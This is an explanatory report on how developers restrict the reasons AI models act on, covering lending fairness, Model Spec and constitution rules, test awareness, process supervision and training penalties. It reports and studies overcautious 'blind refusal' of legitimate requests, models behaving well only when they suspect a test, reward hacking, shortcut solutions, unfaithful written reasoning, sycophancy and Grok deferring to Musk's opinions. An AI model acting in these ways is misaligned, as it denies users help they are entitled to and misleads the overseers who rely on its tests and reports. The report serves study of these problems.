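Experiments on people do not fully solve the problem either. Suppose loan officers receive applications with randomly assigned names and approve half of the applicants under each type of name. The names may have made no difference to anyone, or they may have determined every outcome, helping half of the applicants and harming the other half. Nobody can observe which happened, because an officer who judges the same file again under the other name has already seen it.

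A model is easier to test because a lender can run it twice on the same file. Experiments can therefore test the arrows from the inputs to the decision. Running the model can't test the arrows from race to those inputs, because they depend on how housing, schools and employers have treated people. Everitt and colleagues add that developers often know part of the graph because they designed it, including what the agent observes and what earns it a reward.

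Researchers can also calculate how much an error in the graph would matter. *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning* (Kilbertus, 2021) develops methods for calculating how unfair a seemingly fair model could be if an unrecorded factor influenced several of the variables, up to a chosen strength. Its test cases include the law-school data and a survey of staff in Britain's National Health Service. A lender could use such a calculation to decide whether to rely on a model's apparent fairness, but it would still have to judge how strong the hidden influence could plausibly be.

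### Text has no agreed list of variables

The columns of a loan file can serve as the variables in a causal graph. A letter from the applicant is harder to divide into variables, because it contains facts, tone, dialect, spelling and countless other features, and changing one often changes several others. Two people could divide the same letter differently and reach different conclusions about which paths the model used.

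Ward and colleagues encountered this difficulty when GPT-4 translated instructions for an explosive and then refused once the user mentioned already knowing how to make it. Two explanations fit both responses. Perhaps GPT-4 had not identified the subject until the user named it, in which case it did not intend to teach the user how to make an explosive. Or perhaps it had already identified the subject, and the user's remark changed how it weighed helping the user against avoiding harm. In that case, it may have intended to teach the user.

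For a narrow task, developers can sometimes impose a causal graph. The lender could have one model read the letter and fill in a form recording missed payments, income and length of employment, and have a second model decide from the form alone, which limits its possible grounds to the items on the form. The applicant's dialect could still affect the decision if it caused the first model to misread a statement that a debt had been paid, but the lender could check the form against the letter. A general-purpose model receives too many kinds of request for anyone to design a form for each.

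## How do developers write permitted reasons into instructions for a general-purpose model?

A loan model makes one kind of decision, so its developers can list the grounds for it in advance. A chat model may help the same person with a rash, a tax return and a wedding speech in one afternoon. A single list of permitted grounds for all these tasks would exclude very little. A single list of forbidden grounds would exclude too much, because a fact that should have no effect on one answer can be essential to another. Developers therefore have to tie each ground to a purpose:

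| Fact about the user | What it may affect | What it may not affect |
|---|---|---|
| She is 14 | The wording of a medical answer | Whether the answer is accurate |
| She is short of money | Which phone the model recommends | How carefully it checks her tax return |
| She keeps kosher | The recipes it suggests | How it rates her job application |
| She thinks her essay is excellent | How gently it words its criticism | Its assessment of the essay |

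Even the row about age is too simple. Age may change the content of an answer when it changes which answer is correct, as when the right dose of a medicine depends on the patient's age. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) makes age an official reason to adjust ChatGPT's answers to users aged 13 to 17.

In one example in the October 2025 version, the possible age of a listener affects how much of the truth the model tells. The user asks whether the tooth fairy is real. OpenAI (2025) rejects a plain "no" because a child may be listening, and approves the answer that some people believe in the tooth fairy and some don't.

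### Evidence and the wish for agreement

Suppose a model calculates that a loan will cost $1,200 in interest, and the user objects. If she points out that the loan runs for three years, not four, the model should recalculate, because her evidence is a permitted reason to change the answer. Her wish for agreement is a forbidden reason, so the model should not recalculate if she only insists that the figure must be lower. Developers call it sycophancy when a model flatters a user by giving in this way.

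A user who writes "I'm a pharmacist, and that dose is too high" gives the model some evidence that the dose is wrong and also makes clear which answer she expects. If the model then changes its answer, a reader can't tell which of these two reasons led to the change. A tester would have to vary them separately, for example by having a pharmacist ask about the dose without giving an opinion.

Under the latest version of OpenAI's Model Spec, from October 2026, the model should not tell people what it thinks they want to hear, although it can take a side when asked, as Constantin reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (2026). OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) allows ordinary politeness but not white lies that amount to sycophancy and work against the user's interests. It also treats truthfulness as a default that only an explicit instruction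 can override. A model can therefore write a one-sided speech praising a user if she asks for one, but it should not infer from her tone that she wants one.

### Reasons not to act on other reasons

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz called rules of this kind exclusionary reasons in *Practical Reason and Norms* (1975). An exclusionary reason is a reason not to act on certain other reasons. In one of his examples, Colin has promised his wife that he will base decisions about their son's schooling only on the boy's interests. If the boy went to a private school, Colin couldn't give up his job and write a book. That is a real reason against private school, but the promise excludes it, without favouring any particular school.

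Excluding a reason is different from giving it a low weight. Suppose a user asks a chat model whether to upgrade to a paid plan. The upgrade is worth 3 points to her, its price costs her 5, and the company gains 4. A model that weighs everything gets 3 + 4 − 5 = 2 and recommends the upgrade. A model that excludes the company's gain gets 3 − 5 = −2 and doesn't. If the developers only reduced the company's gain to 1 point, that gain would still decide every case in which the user's own benefits and costs were equal. If the upgrade were worth 6 points to the user, the model that excludes the company's gain would recommend it, even though the company would profit.

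Raz's exclusionary reasons restrict what people act on, not what they think about. In Raz's example, Colin can think about the book he wants to write as long as it doesn't influence his choice of school for his son. Similarly, a model that must not act on its developer's profit may still mention that the developer profits from an upgrade, and perhaps it should.

Some philosophers object that a strong enough reason should always count. If the school fees would bankrupt the family, Colin would be foolish to ignore that. Raz answers that exclusionary reasons have a limited scope, and bankruptcy may fall outside the scope of Colin's. A developer who writes an exclusion therefore has to decide which reasons it covers.

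OpenAI's Model Spec ranks instructions by who gave them. OpenAI's own rules come first, then those of developers who build on its models, then those of users. Content from a lower level must not influence how the model interprets a higher-level rule, even if a user argues that thousands of people will die unless the model complies. The model is not supposed to weigh those deaths against the rule. Excluding this reason is sensible when anyone can type such a claim, though the exclusion would also apply to a true claim.

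Other exclusions rule out one use of a fact but allow another. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage about a user who might later regret sending an angry email. The model may tell her that she might regret it, but it may not treat its prediction of what she would decide on reflection as a decision she has already made.

### Where the information came from

Helen Nissenbaum, a philosopher of information technology, developed contextual integrity as a theory of privacy. In her view, privacy requires information to move in ways that fit the setting in which people shared it, but doesn't require them to keep it secret. She describes each movement of information by its sender, its recipient, the person it concerns, the type of information and the terms on which it passes. For example, a doctor may tell a specialist in confidence about a patient's depression. If the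 doctor tells the patient's employer the same fact, the disclosure is wrong because the recipient has changed.

A user of a chat model that remembers earlier conversations might ask for advice about morning sickness in March, then ask it in May to suggest a restaurant and draft an email to a client. The model may consider her pregnancy when choosing a restaurant, but it should not mention it in the email. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes a new subsection of the Model Spec on how conversations and memories should inform a model's understanding of what people want. In Mowshowitz's summary of the guidance, the model should adapt to what it knows about a user without overgeneralising, overriding the details of her request or revealing private information.

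Models have had difficulty making such distinctions. *Blind Refusal* (Pattison, Manuali and Lazar, 2026) cites a 2025 experiment, based on Nissenbaum's theory, in which commercial models missed changes of context that people recognised.

Contextual integrity is also an incomplete way to restrict reasons, because it covers how information moves more fully than how the recipient uses it. For example, a lender that may ask about marital status still needs a separate rule against using the answer to judge creditworthiness. Raz's idea supplies the form for such a rule.

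### Rules about the company's own interests

Some of developers' clearest restrictions on a model's reasons concern the developers themselves. In the "No other objectives" section of its Model Spec, OpenAI allows its models to pursue only goals that follow from the Spec and from legitimate instructions. It explicitly forbids goals such as "revenue or upsell for OpenAI or other large language model providers", self-preservation, and enforcing laws or morality. A model may consider these only as a means of following its instructions. That wording dates from October 2025. OpenAI has since reorganized the document around five values, introduced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, but Mowshowitz compared the two versions and considered them similar in philosophy and practice.

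The 2025 version illustrates the rule with a user on the free plan who has little money and wants quick coding hints and help with emails. The approved answer compares the plans and suggests that the free one may be enough. The rejected answer urges the user to upgrade, which fits the user's needs so badly that a reader might well suspect a breach. A breach would be harder to spot with a heavy user, because OpenAI accepts that a paid plan is sometimes the best choice, and the recommendation would look the same whether the model based it on her needs or on the company's revenue. A tester could describe the same needs and prices to the model under a rival company's name and see whether its advice changes.

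Mowshowitz complains that many of the examples OpenAI added in 2026 have "overdetermined answers", so they don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. The older free-plan example has the same weakness. The user's budget and her light use both favour the free plan, so a model that always recommended the cheapest option would also get it right. A better example would involve a user for whom the paid plan was only slightly worse.

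OpenAI also promises to optimise its models' answers for users' benefit, not for revenue or for time on the site that doesn't benefit them. It says such promises go beyond "directly measurable model behavior" to its intentions in training. For example, when an answer ends with a follow-up question, nobody can tell from the answer whether OpenAI rewarded the model for keeping people talking. An auditor would need to inspect the training rewards.

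Some of OpenAI's interests still matter under the Model Spec, since one of its stated goals is to protect the company from legal and reputational harm. OpenAI explains that the document's goals help to resolve ambiguities in the rules but are not direct instructions to the model.

Anthropic makes a similar distinction in the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026. Anthropic asks Claude to weigh the legal, financial and reputational harm that Claude's own behaviour could cause the company. Beyond that, Anthropic's interests "should not receive any special weight" in how Claude informs, advises or helps people. If Claude would help a journalist with a critical story about another company, it should help in the same way with one about Anthropic.

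Claude therefore may not use an advantage to Anthropic as a reason. The journalist example suggests a counterfactual test, which is to give Claude the same evidence about Anthropic and another company and compare the drafts. A single draft reveals little, because a cautious article about Anthropic might reflect weak evidence. The example also settles whether Claude may help write a critical story that could harm Anthropic's finances, which the general wording leaves open.

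Anthropic generally prefers cultivating good judgement to imposing rules, and it tries to explain the rules it does impose. It worries, for example, that a model trained always to recommend professional help when someone discusses their emotions, even when this won't help, may learn to care more about covering itself than about the person it is talking to. A reader can't tell which concern led to an appropriate referral, because the two lead to different behaviour only when a referral is useless.

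Explanations can also limit misreadings. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) found that models trained on bare rules sometimes reinterpreted them to justify harmful acts, and did so less often when the training material explained the rules. But a model that knows the purpose of a rule may decide that the purpose doesn't apply in a particular case. Anthropic therefore keeps a few absolute prohibitions, such as the one on helping to create biological weapons, which Claude is supposed to follow however persuasive the argument against them. OpenAI favours rules specific enough that a second reader can tell whether an answer complies. This makes outputs easier to audit, but not the reasons behind them.

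xAI, the company Elon Musk founded, had to write a restriction on reasons after a failure. It released Grok 4 in July 2025, and users soon noticed that the model sometimes searched for Musk's posts when they asked its opinion on contested subjects such as the Israeli–Palestinian conflict. xAI explained that the model had reasoned that an AI has no opinions, and had then looked for the views of Musk or the company in order to align itself with them. The company added an instruction that Grok's answers must come from its independent analysis, "not from any stated beliefs of past Grok, Elon Musk, or xAI".

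This instruction forbids Grok from basing its opinions on Musk's. Users found the problem because the product displayed Grok's searches. They could not have detected it from the final answers alone, because a model can agree with Musk after considering a subject independently. An end to the searches would not prove that Grok was complying, since it may have learned Musk's opinions during training. Comparing Grok's answers with Musk's on many subjects, including some on which he holds unusual views, would be more informative. The exclusion should also apply only when Grok is forming its own opinion, because Musk's posts are the right evidence when a user asks what Musk thinks.

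### "This may be a test"

A model that suspects it is being tested might behave well for that reason. Even if its behaviour is faultless, this is a poor reason to behave well, because it no longer applies when the model believes the situation is real.

Suppose a model acts harmfully in 1% of tasks when it suspects a test and in 20% when it doesn't. It recognises 90% of tests, so testers observe a rate of 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 20% = 2.9%. In real use it mistakes 5% of tasks for tests, so the rate there is 0.05 × 1% + 0.95 × 20%, or about 19%. The testers would underestimate the real rate more than sixfold. If the model became better at telling tests from real use, its test results would improve while its conduct in real use got worse.

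A model that is unsure whether anyone is watching may behave well everywhere. This is useful as a second safeguard, but it works only while the model cannot tell tests from real tasks. Suspecting a test can also make a model behave worse. For example, it may delete files it would otherwise have left alone because it assumes they are not real.

The 2026 Model Spec is meant to stop a model from disregarding side effects because it thinks a task isn't real. According to the passage Mowshowitz quotes, the model should treat the side effects of its actions as real unless explicitly instructed otherwise, even when a task shows signs of being a simulation, a training run or an evaluation. Users and developers can't override this rule. Mowshowitz objects that it should cover all the effects of an action, not only side effects. The 2025 version contained a similar rule, which OpenAI justified partly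 by the need to measure safety properly. Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude should likewise behave consistently whether or not it thinks someone is testing it.

The rule allows a model to mention that a task looks artificial. It also allows a developer to state that a set of files is disposable, which is a legitimate reason for the model to delete them. Someone who reads only the outputs can't detect a breach from a single test, because good behaviour looks the same whatever the model's reason for it. Testers can run the same task with and without the obvious signs of a test, but they can't be sure that removing the signs convinced the model the task was real.

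### Refusing because a rule exists

The mere existence of a rule can also become an operative reason for refusing to help. Pattison and colleagues call it blind refusal when a model declines to help someone break a rule without regard to whether the rule is defensible. They generated 1,290 requests from imaginary users, each asking for practical help in getting around a rule. They sorted the requests into five families:

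- The rule is just, so a model should refuse. These cases served as a control.
- The authority is illegitimate, for example because it has exceeded its jurisdiction.
- The content of the rule is indefensible, for example because it is arbitrary or obsolete.
- The rule is reasonable, but someone is applying it unfairly, for example retroactively.
- The rule is valid, but the user has a compelling reason to break it.

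A defeated rule is one that the user has good reason not to follow. The researchers combined four kinds of defeated rule with 19 types of authority, including national governments, landlords, schools and families. One request came from a journalist working under authoritarian censorship. An automated check rejected cases in which a reasonable person could have defended the rule.

Eighteen configurations of models from seven families, including GPT-5.4, Claude 4.6 and Grok 4, received the requests, and GPT-5.4 classified their answers. The models refused 75.4% of the requests that involved a defeated rule. This figure includes answers that offered sympathy or legal alternatives but no way to do what the user had asked. The models helped in 24.6% of these cases, compared with 4.2% of the control cases, so the quality of the rule had some effect on their answers.

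The models may have refused some requests for a different reason, because 57.4% of the requests involving defeated rules called for information that could be dangerous in itself. They still refused 59.6% of the remaining requests. Models that helped more often did not necessarily show better judgement. Grok 4 helped with 58.0% of the requests involving defeated rules, but also with 33.5% of those involving just rules. The GPT-5.4 models helped with at most 10.8% of the requests involving defeated rules.

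The model discussed whether the rule deserved compliance in 57.5% of cases with a defeated rule, and in 56.5% of the refusals among those cases. About 43% of all answers to these requests raised the issue and then declined to help. Pattison and colleagues conclude that the models can reason about whether a rule is legitimate, but that this reasoning often doesn't affect what they do. In this report's terms, the defect in the rule would be a stated consideration and a justifying reason for helping, but not an operative one.

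The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than it appears from the figures. The classifier counted a model as engaging with the issue even if the model decided that the rule was sound, and human reviewers who checked 200 cases found engagement less often than the classifier did. The control cases were separate stories, not the same requests with only the quality of the rule changed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the rule's quality. The researchers also made sure that each story contained enough facts to judge the rule, whereas a model in use has only the user's account of a landlord or an employer.

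Raz's theory helps explain what is wrong with a blind refusal. He thought an authority's orders can exclude other reasons only if the authority is legitimate, and only within its scope. A model that treats every housing association's rule as final applies neither condition. OpenAI's Model Spec partly supports caution about laws, because it lists violations of law among the things its highest-level rules are meant to prevent, but it gives no comparable status to the rules of a club.

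### A draft for the lender

Suppose the lender now gives a general-purpose model each applicant's file and covering letter, with these instructions:

1. Recommend approval or refusal according to how likely the applicant is to repay.
2. Base the recommendation only on repayment history, income, savings, existing debts and time in the current job.
3. Do not act on race, sex, religion, marital status or receipt of public assistance, or on anything that stands in for them.
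4. Use the applicant's dialect and spelling only to work out what the letter means.
5. Do not act on the applicant's wish for approval, the lender's income from fees or signs that the application is a test.
6. If a fact outside rule 2 seems important, refer the application to a loan officer and name the fact.

Rule 3 is needed even though rule 2 lists the permitted grounds, because a permitted ground can reflect a forbidden one. One applicant has been in her job for only four months because she left the previous one to have a baby. Rule 2 lets the model count her short time in the job against her. Rule 3 arguably forbids this, though careful readers could disagree. The lender could settle the matter by telling the model to ignore breaks for parental leave.

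Another applicant lives on a disability benefit that will end in three months. The model may consider her income but not her receipt of public assistance. A workable reading is that the model should treat her like someone with the same income from a job contract ending on the same day, but the draft doesn't specify this.

The phrase "stands in for" doesn't specify which definition of a proxy applies. If correlation with race is enough to make a factor a proxy, rule 3 probably forbids considering savings, which rule 2 permits. The lender has to choose a definition and state which rule takes priority.

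Rule 5 has the same problem as the pharmacist's message. An applicant who writes "Without a car I'll lose my job" is both pleading for approval and giving evidence about her future income.

"Act on" is ambiguous because a reason can influence a model's estimate without changing its recommendation, just as a motivating factor in law need not be a but-for cause. If an applicant's religion raises the model's estimate of her risk from 6% to 8%, and the lender refuses only people above 10%, the recommendation stays the same. A lender that wants to forbid any influence should apply rule 3 to the estimate as well.

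Rule 6 prevents absurd results, such as refusing someone who mentions that she will inherit a house next month. But a referral is itself a decision, and it makes the applicant wait. If the model found "important" facts more often in letters from people with foreign names, it could cite a plausible fact for each referral and still be acting on a forbidden reason. The lender would need to extend rule 3 to referrals, then test whether changing the names on the letters changes which applicants the model refers.

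## Does checking each reasoning step ensure right answers for the right reasons?

Language models often write out their working before they answer, so developers can grade the working as well as the answer. Suppose they ask a model how much simple interest a $2,000 loan at 5% a year costs over four years. The correct answer is $400, and a model could reach it in either of these ways:

| | Sound solution | Flawed solution |
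|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | 5% of $2,000 is $100 | 5% of $2,000 is $200 |
| Step 2 | 4 years × $100 = $400 | 2 years × $200 = $400 |
| Reward for the answer | 1 | 1 |
| Grades for the steps | Correct, correct | Incorrect, incorrect |

The flawed solution doubles the yearly interest and halves the number of years, so the errors cancel. Outcome supervision rewards a model only for its final answer, so it reinforces both the flawed solution and the sound one. Process supervision grades each step and reinforces only the sound one. On other loans, a model that doubles the interest may get the wrong answer because no second mistake cancels the first.

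### How a step grader works

People can't grade every step that a model writes during training, so developers train a second model, called a process reward model, to imitate human grades. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) describes an early one. Annotators compared a model's solution with a reference solution and marked the first major mistake, meaning a false statement or a step that the model would have to undo to reach the right solution. Steps before the mistake counted as correct, and the mistake and all later steps as incorrect. The researchers collected 9,856 labels from 1,560 solutions and trained a language model to predict the label after each step.

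A step grader can choose among finished solutions. Suppose a model writes three solutions to the interest problem. Two of them answer $400, and the grader gives the sound one a score of 0.9 and the flawed one 0.2. The third answers $800 and gets 0.7. The scores for $400 add up to 1.1, so $400 is chosen, and the user sees the sound solution because it scored higher than the flawed one. Uesato and colleagues did this with 96 solutions per problem.

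The grader can also guide training. The model proposes 96 possible next steps, the grader picks the best one, and the process repeats until the model reaches an answer. The model then trains on the resulting solutions.

### Similar answers, different working

Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind compared the two kinds of supervision on grade-school word problems. They counted wrong answers and asked people to look for faulty steps in solutions that reached correct answers. Their step-trained grader learned from human labels, while the outcome-trained grader learned only from whether each solution ended in the right answer.

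| What the model learned from | How the final solution was chosen | Wrong answers | Correct answers with faulty steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Worked solutions by people | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Final answers | Outcome-trained grader | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Worked solutions by people | Outcome-trained grader | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Worked solutions by people | Step-trained grader | 14.1% | 3.5% |

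Training on final answers alone produced almost as many correct answers as training on worked solutions, but more of those answers had faulty working. One such model correctly calculated that a man uses 12 face masks in two days, after writing that "there are 2 days in a day". The figures for faulty steps are rough because they come from 200 correct answers per model and the raters often disagreed. The 19.8% figure would be 7.9% if both raters had to find a fault, and 31.7% if one was enough.

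Surprisingly, the outcome-trained grader's predictions matched the human step labels more often (85%) than its own training labels (77%), perhaps because spotting a bad step is easier than working out the answer. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly reports that rewarding a judge only for correct verdicts on final answers also improved its checking of steps.

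Uesato and colleagues warn that this may not extend beyond mathematics, where faulty steps seldom lead to correct answers. Elsewhere, bad behaviour can improve the outcome that developers measure. An assistant rewarded for users' overall satisfaction could earn more reward by getting them to want things that are easier to provide. If people instead grade each action on its merits, the assistant gets no reward for later changes in what users want.

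In 2023, Hunter Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI repeated the comparison on harder competition problems, using about 800,000 human step labels. This time process supervision also produced clearly better answers. Their model solved 78% of a representative set of test problems.

### Why many developers returned to grading answers

Step graders did not become the standard way to train reasoning models. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a model, R1-Zero, that was rewarded only for correct final answers and the right format. Its accuracy on a 2024 high-school mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. DeepSeek avoided learned graders for both steps and final answers because they were prone to reward hacking, in which a model scores well by exploiting the grading instead of doing the task. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), DeepSeek had tried step graders, also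 called process reward models, and abandoned them, partly because it is hard to define a single step in general reasoning or judge whether it is right.

Later tests support DeepSeek's concern. *EST-PRM* (2026) examined five public step graders and found that edits that did not affect a solution's correctness could change its score. Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) note in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* that prominent published training recipes mainly reward outcomes.

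A proof has no final number to compare, so developers have to grade the working. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a verifier to read a whole proof, list its faults and give it a score of 0, 0.5 or 1. At first they rewarded the verifier only for matching an expert's score, so it could get full marks by scoring a bad proof correctly but inventing the faults. They then trained another model to check whether the listed faults were real. By that model's ratings, the quality of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its scores stayed equally accurate. With this training, DeepSeek's proof-writing model scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a competition for undergraduates in which the best human score was 90.

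*LeanPRM* (2026) uses Lean, a program that checks formal proofs, to produce step labels for training a verifier that reads proofs in ordinary language.

### Correct answers by shortcut

Even if every step in a solution is correct, the solution may not establish its answer. One model had to identify a thallium salt that was 81% metal by mass. It recalled thallium sulphate and confirmed that the sulphate fitted, but it didn't rule out the carbonate (87%) or the nitrate (77%) because it never calculated their figures.

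This example comes from Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, who call the practice solution hacking. They ask three questions about a solution:

- Does the shortcut replace an essential step that the problem is meant to test?
- Does it bypass the ability being tested? An unusual but legitimate method does not count.
- Does the reasoning establish the answer, or only show that a guess fits?

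To apply these questions at scale, the researchers first had experts with PhDs label 300 solutions in mathematics, physics and chemistry. They used some of the labels to refine the instructions for an automatic judge, a panel of three language models that decides by majority vote. The judge receives the problem and the solution but not the correct answer. When one of the three models produced the solution, it does not vote, and the other two must agree.

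The judge flagged 2.2% of solutions to common problems, 28.3% at Olympiad level and 37.4% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions. These rates include solutions with wrong answers. On the two harder levels, the flagged share of *correct* answers ranged from 8.2% to 44.1% across eleven models. Five of them illustrate the effect on scores:

| Model | Correct answers | Share of these flagged | Correct and not flagged |
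|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 48.1% | 21.0% | 38.0% |
| Kimi-K3 | 46.9% | 11.0% | 41.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 44.0% | 8.2% | 40.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.0% | 23.7% | 26.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 10.1% | 44.1% | 5.7% |

GPT-5.5 has the most correct answers, but it falls behind Kimi-K3 and Gemini once the flagged ones are removed. Gemini's low flag rate should be treated with some caution because Gemini was on the panel, and flagging its solutions took two votes out of two, compared with two out of three for most other models.

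The judge agreed with the experts on 75.4% of solutions, up from 71.6% for a single model. It missed 39% of the shortcuts that experts had confirmed and wrongly flagged 17% of the clean solutions. The earlier single-model judge had accepted a model's claim to have checked exhaustively that a number was prime, though the number equals 23² × 1867. The researchers tightened the later instructions in response. Ren and colleagues conclude that their shortcut rates are lower bounds, but a judge that misses 39% and wrongly flags 17% would overcount whenever fewer than about 30% of solutions were really shortcuts. The false-alarm rate must be much lower on common problems, where the judge flagged almost nothing, so the increase in shortcuts with difficulty is more trustworthy than any particular percentage.

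The researchers also tried telling models not to use shortcuts. Each of the four versions of this instruction let a model say it could not solve the problem rigorously. The strictest version required the model to name its method before starting and mark each key step as derived or guessed. Across three models on the harder problems, it reduced flagged solutions from 22.3% to 6.9%. Correct answers fell from 41.5% to 33.3%, but answers that were both correct and unflagged fell only from 34.7% to 31.3%. The models declined to answer 22.5% of the time.

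More than half of the lost score had therefore come from flagged answers, though the instruction also suppressed some honest solutions. A milder version, which allowed searching where it was the intended method, kept the share of unflagged correct answers at 35.1%. On competition mathematics, asking models to prove that no other answer was possible raised the share of unflagged correct answers from 51.9% to 56.2%. Some of the fall in flagged solutions may reflect better presentation, because it was measured by the same judge, which misses many shortcuts.

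Some flagged solutions are also sound. One problem asked for six consecutive primes with a given 32-digit product. The model estimated their size from the sixth root, tested the odd numbers nearby and multiplied candidates until the product matched. A number has only one factorisation into primes, so a match proves the answer. The model avoided the number theory the examiners wanted to test, but anyone who only needed the primes could rely on the result.

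Ordinary step checking is a poor way to find shortcuts. When Ren and colleagues applied a step checker to solutions with correct answers, it passed 14.7% of the shortcut solutions and found errors in 53.0% of the honest ones. The checker flags small slips in honest derivations, but it finds nothing wrong with a shortcut that reaches the answer through an error-free search.

### Did the steps produce the answer?

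*Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov et al., 2026) distinguishes two properties of written reasoning. Reasoning is valid if its steps are correct and consistent with one another and with the conclusion, and faithful if it reflects the information the model relied on. To test for faithfulness, the paper suggests changing a step that should affect the answer and seeing whether the answer changes.

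Step graders check only whether each step is valid. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) describes how researchers traced the internal calculations of Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, as it added 36 and 59. The model combined addition with something like a lookup table for numbers of about that size. When asked how it got the answer, it described adding the digits and carrying the one. A step grader would approve this explanation because the method is valid, but the explanation omits part of what produced the answer.

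Puduppully and colleagues trained small models on artificial word problems in which a program can check every step. A model trained only on valid reasoning still gave invalid reasoning for 31.6% of its correct answers on the hardest problems. Another model, trained on reasoning from unrelated problems, answered 82% of problems correctly within the range of difficulty it had trained on, although none of its reasoning was valid. It can't have derived these answers from the steps it wrote.

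Most of that model's successes were on short problems. On problems with fifteen operations, it got 20% right, while the model trained on valid working got 98.8%. Always answering zero would have scored about 15%. The content of the steps seems to matter more when a problem is too long to solve without them. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) found a similar pattern in large models, whose written reasoning more closely tracked how their answers formed on hard questions than on easy ones.

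Even within one solution, only some steps affect the answer. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, cut off models' reasoning after each sentence and made them answer immediately. Looking only at cases where the reasoning had made a substantial difference, they found that the models usually settled on an answer well before they stopped writing, often after one decisive sentence. In tests on OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, altering a fifth of the numbers up to that point left the answer unchanged in 61% of runs, compared with 95% when the altered numbers came later. The later text often included apparent rechecking, and a step grader would give full marks to a valid recheck even if it had no effect on the answer.

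### Proofs and loan decisions

In mathematics, a valid proof may be enough. If Lean accepts a proof, the theorem follows from the axioms, whether the model found the proof through a general insight or by trying thousands of possibilities. Readers still have to confirm that the formal statement means what they think it means, but they need to know how the model found the proof only if they want to predict whether it could prove another theorem.

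In a loan decision, true and relevant facts can support either result. Suppose two applicants each have a good income, one late payment and eight months in their current job, but one lives in the north and the other in the south. The model recommends approving the northern applicant because her income covers the repayments and one late payment is minor. It recommends refusing the southern applicant because a late payment and a short time in the job suggest risk.

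A grader who reads either recommendation alone may find nothing wrong with it, because each cites only permitted grounds, even though postcode determined which ones the model emphasised. Valid proofs from consistent axioms can't support opposite conclusions in this way. Penalising any mention of postcode might only teach the model to leave it out of the explanation.

The lender could make its decisions more like proofs by setting a fixed number of points for each fact and a fixed pass mark. The written steps would then determine the result, and a grader could catch any departure from the rules. But the lender would lose the flexibility that made a general-purpose model attractive, such as recognising that a late payment was the bank's own mistake. If the lender keeps that flexibility, it has to compare decisions across applicants and also grade the argument for each one.

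## Can a model be trained or edited to ignore a feature?

Suppose the lender submits the same applications with northern and southern postcodes and finds that the postcode changes some decisions. To stop this, the lender could penalise reliance on postcode during training, tell the finished model to ignore postcodes, or alter the model's internal calculations. It could also switch to a model designed so that it can use only permitted grounds.

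### Penalising the wrong reasons during training

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, proposed penalising a neural network for relying on inputs that a person has marked as irrelevant. Training minimises a quantity called the loss, which in their method has three terms:

Loss = −Σ *y*(*n*, *k*) · log *p*(*n*, *k*) + λ₁ Σ [*A*(*n*, *d*) · *g*(*n*, *d*)]² + λ₂ Σ *θ*(*i*)²

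- The first term measures prediction error. For example *n*, *y* is 1 for the correct class *k* and 0 for the others, and *p* is the probability the model gives to each class. A model that gives the correct class a probability of 95% adds 0.05 to the loss, and one that gives it 10% adds 2.3.
- The second term penalises the wrong reasons. *A* is 1 if an annotator marked input *d* as irrelevant in example *n*, and 0 otherwise. The input gradient *g* measures how fast the logarithms of the model's probabilities, added up over the classes, change when that input changes slightly.
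- The third term, called regularisation, discourages large parameters *θ*, which tend to make a model fit accidents in its data.

The numbers λ₁ and λ₂ set how much the last two terms count.

A simplified version of this penalty would solve the lender's original problem. Let the model's score be *a* · *r* + *b* · *z*, where *r* is repayment history and *z* is postcode. The two inputs are equal in every past record, so the prediction error depends only on *a* + *b*, and ordinary training ended with each weight at one half. If the lender adds a penalty of λ₁*b*², the loss is lowest at *a* = 1 and *b* = 0, which is the history model. The lender doesn't need to find examples of the two kinds of applicant missing from its records.

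Deleting the postcode column from a loan file would have had the same effect. The penalty is more useful when the irrelevant part varies from case to case or the annotator may have marked it imprecisely.

Ross and colleagues tested the penalty on pictures of handwritten digits. A small network correctly identified 96% of new digits. They put a grey square in a randomly chosen corner of each picture. In the training pictures, the shade of the square depended on the digit, from white for 0 to dark grey for 9, but in the test pictures it was random. A network trained on these pictures scored 99.6% in training but only 55% in the test. In one case, it read a 7 as a 3 because of the square. When they marked the squares as irrelevant and trained the network with the penalty, its test accuracy returned to the original level.

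λ₁ is hard to choose because accuracy on examples held back from training is a poor guide when those examples contain the same misleading pattern. Ross and colleagues suggest making the first two terms about equal in size. With a much larger penalty, their network did no better than guessing.

When nobody knows in advance which inputs are irrelevant, Ross and colleagues train one model, find the inputs it is most sensitive to, and train a second model with a penalty for sensitivity to those inputs. They repeat this until accuracy falls or the models stop changing, which produces a series of models that rely on different inputs. An expert then chooses among them. Changing the random seed also gave D'Amour and colleagues models that relied on different inputs, but those differences arose by chance.

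On artificial images that either of two rules could classify, the first network used one rule, the second used the other, and the third could only guess because no rule remained. On the digits with grey squares, the second model already matched the original accuracy, although nobody had marked the squares. The last models in the series sometimes went back to using the squares, so an expert can't just choose the latest one.

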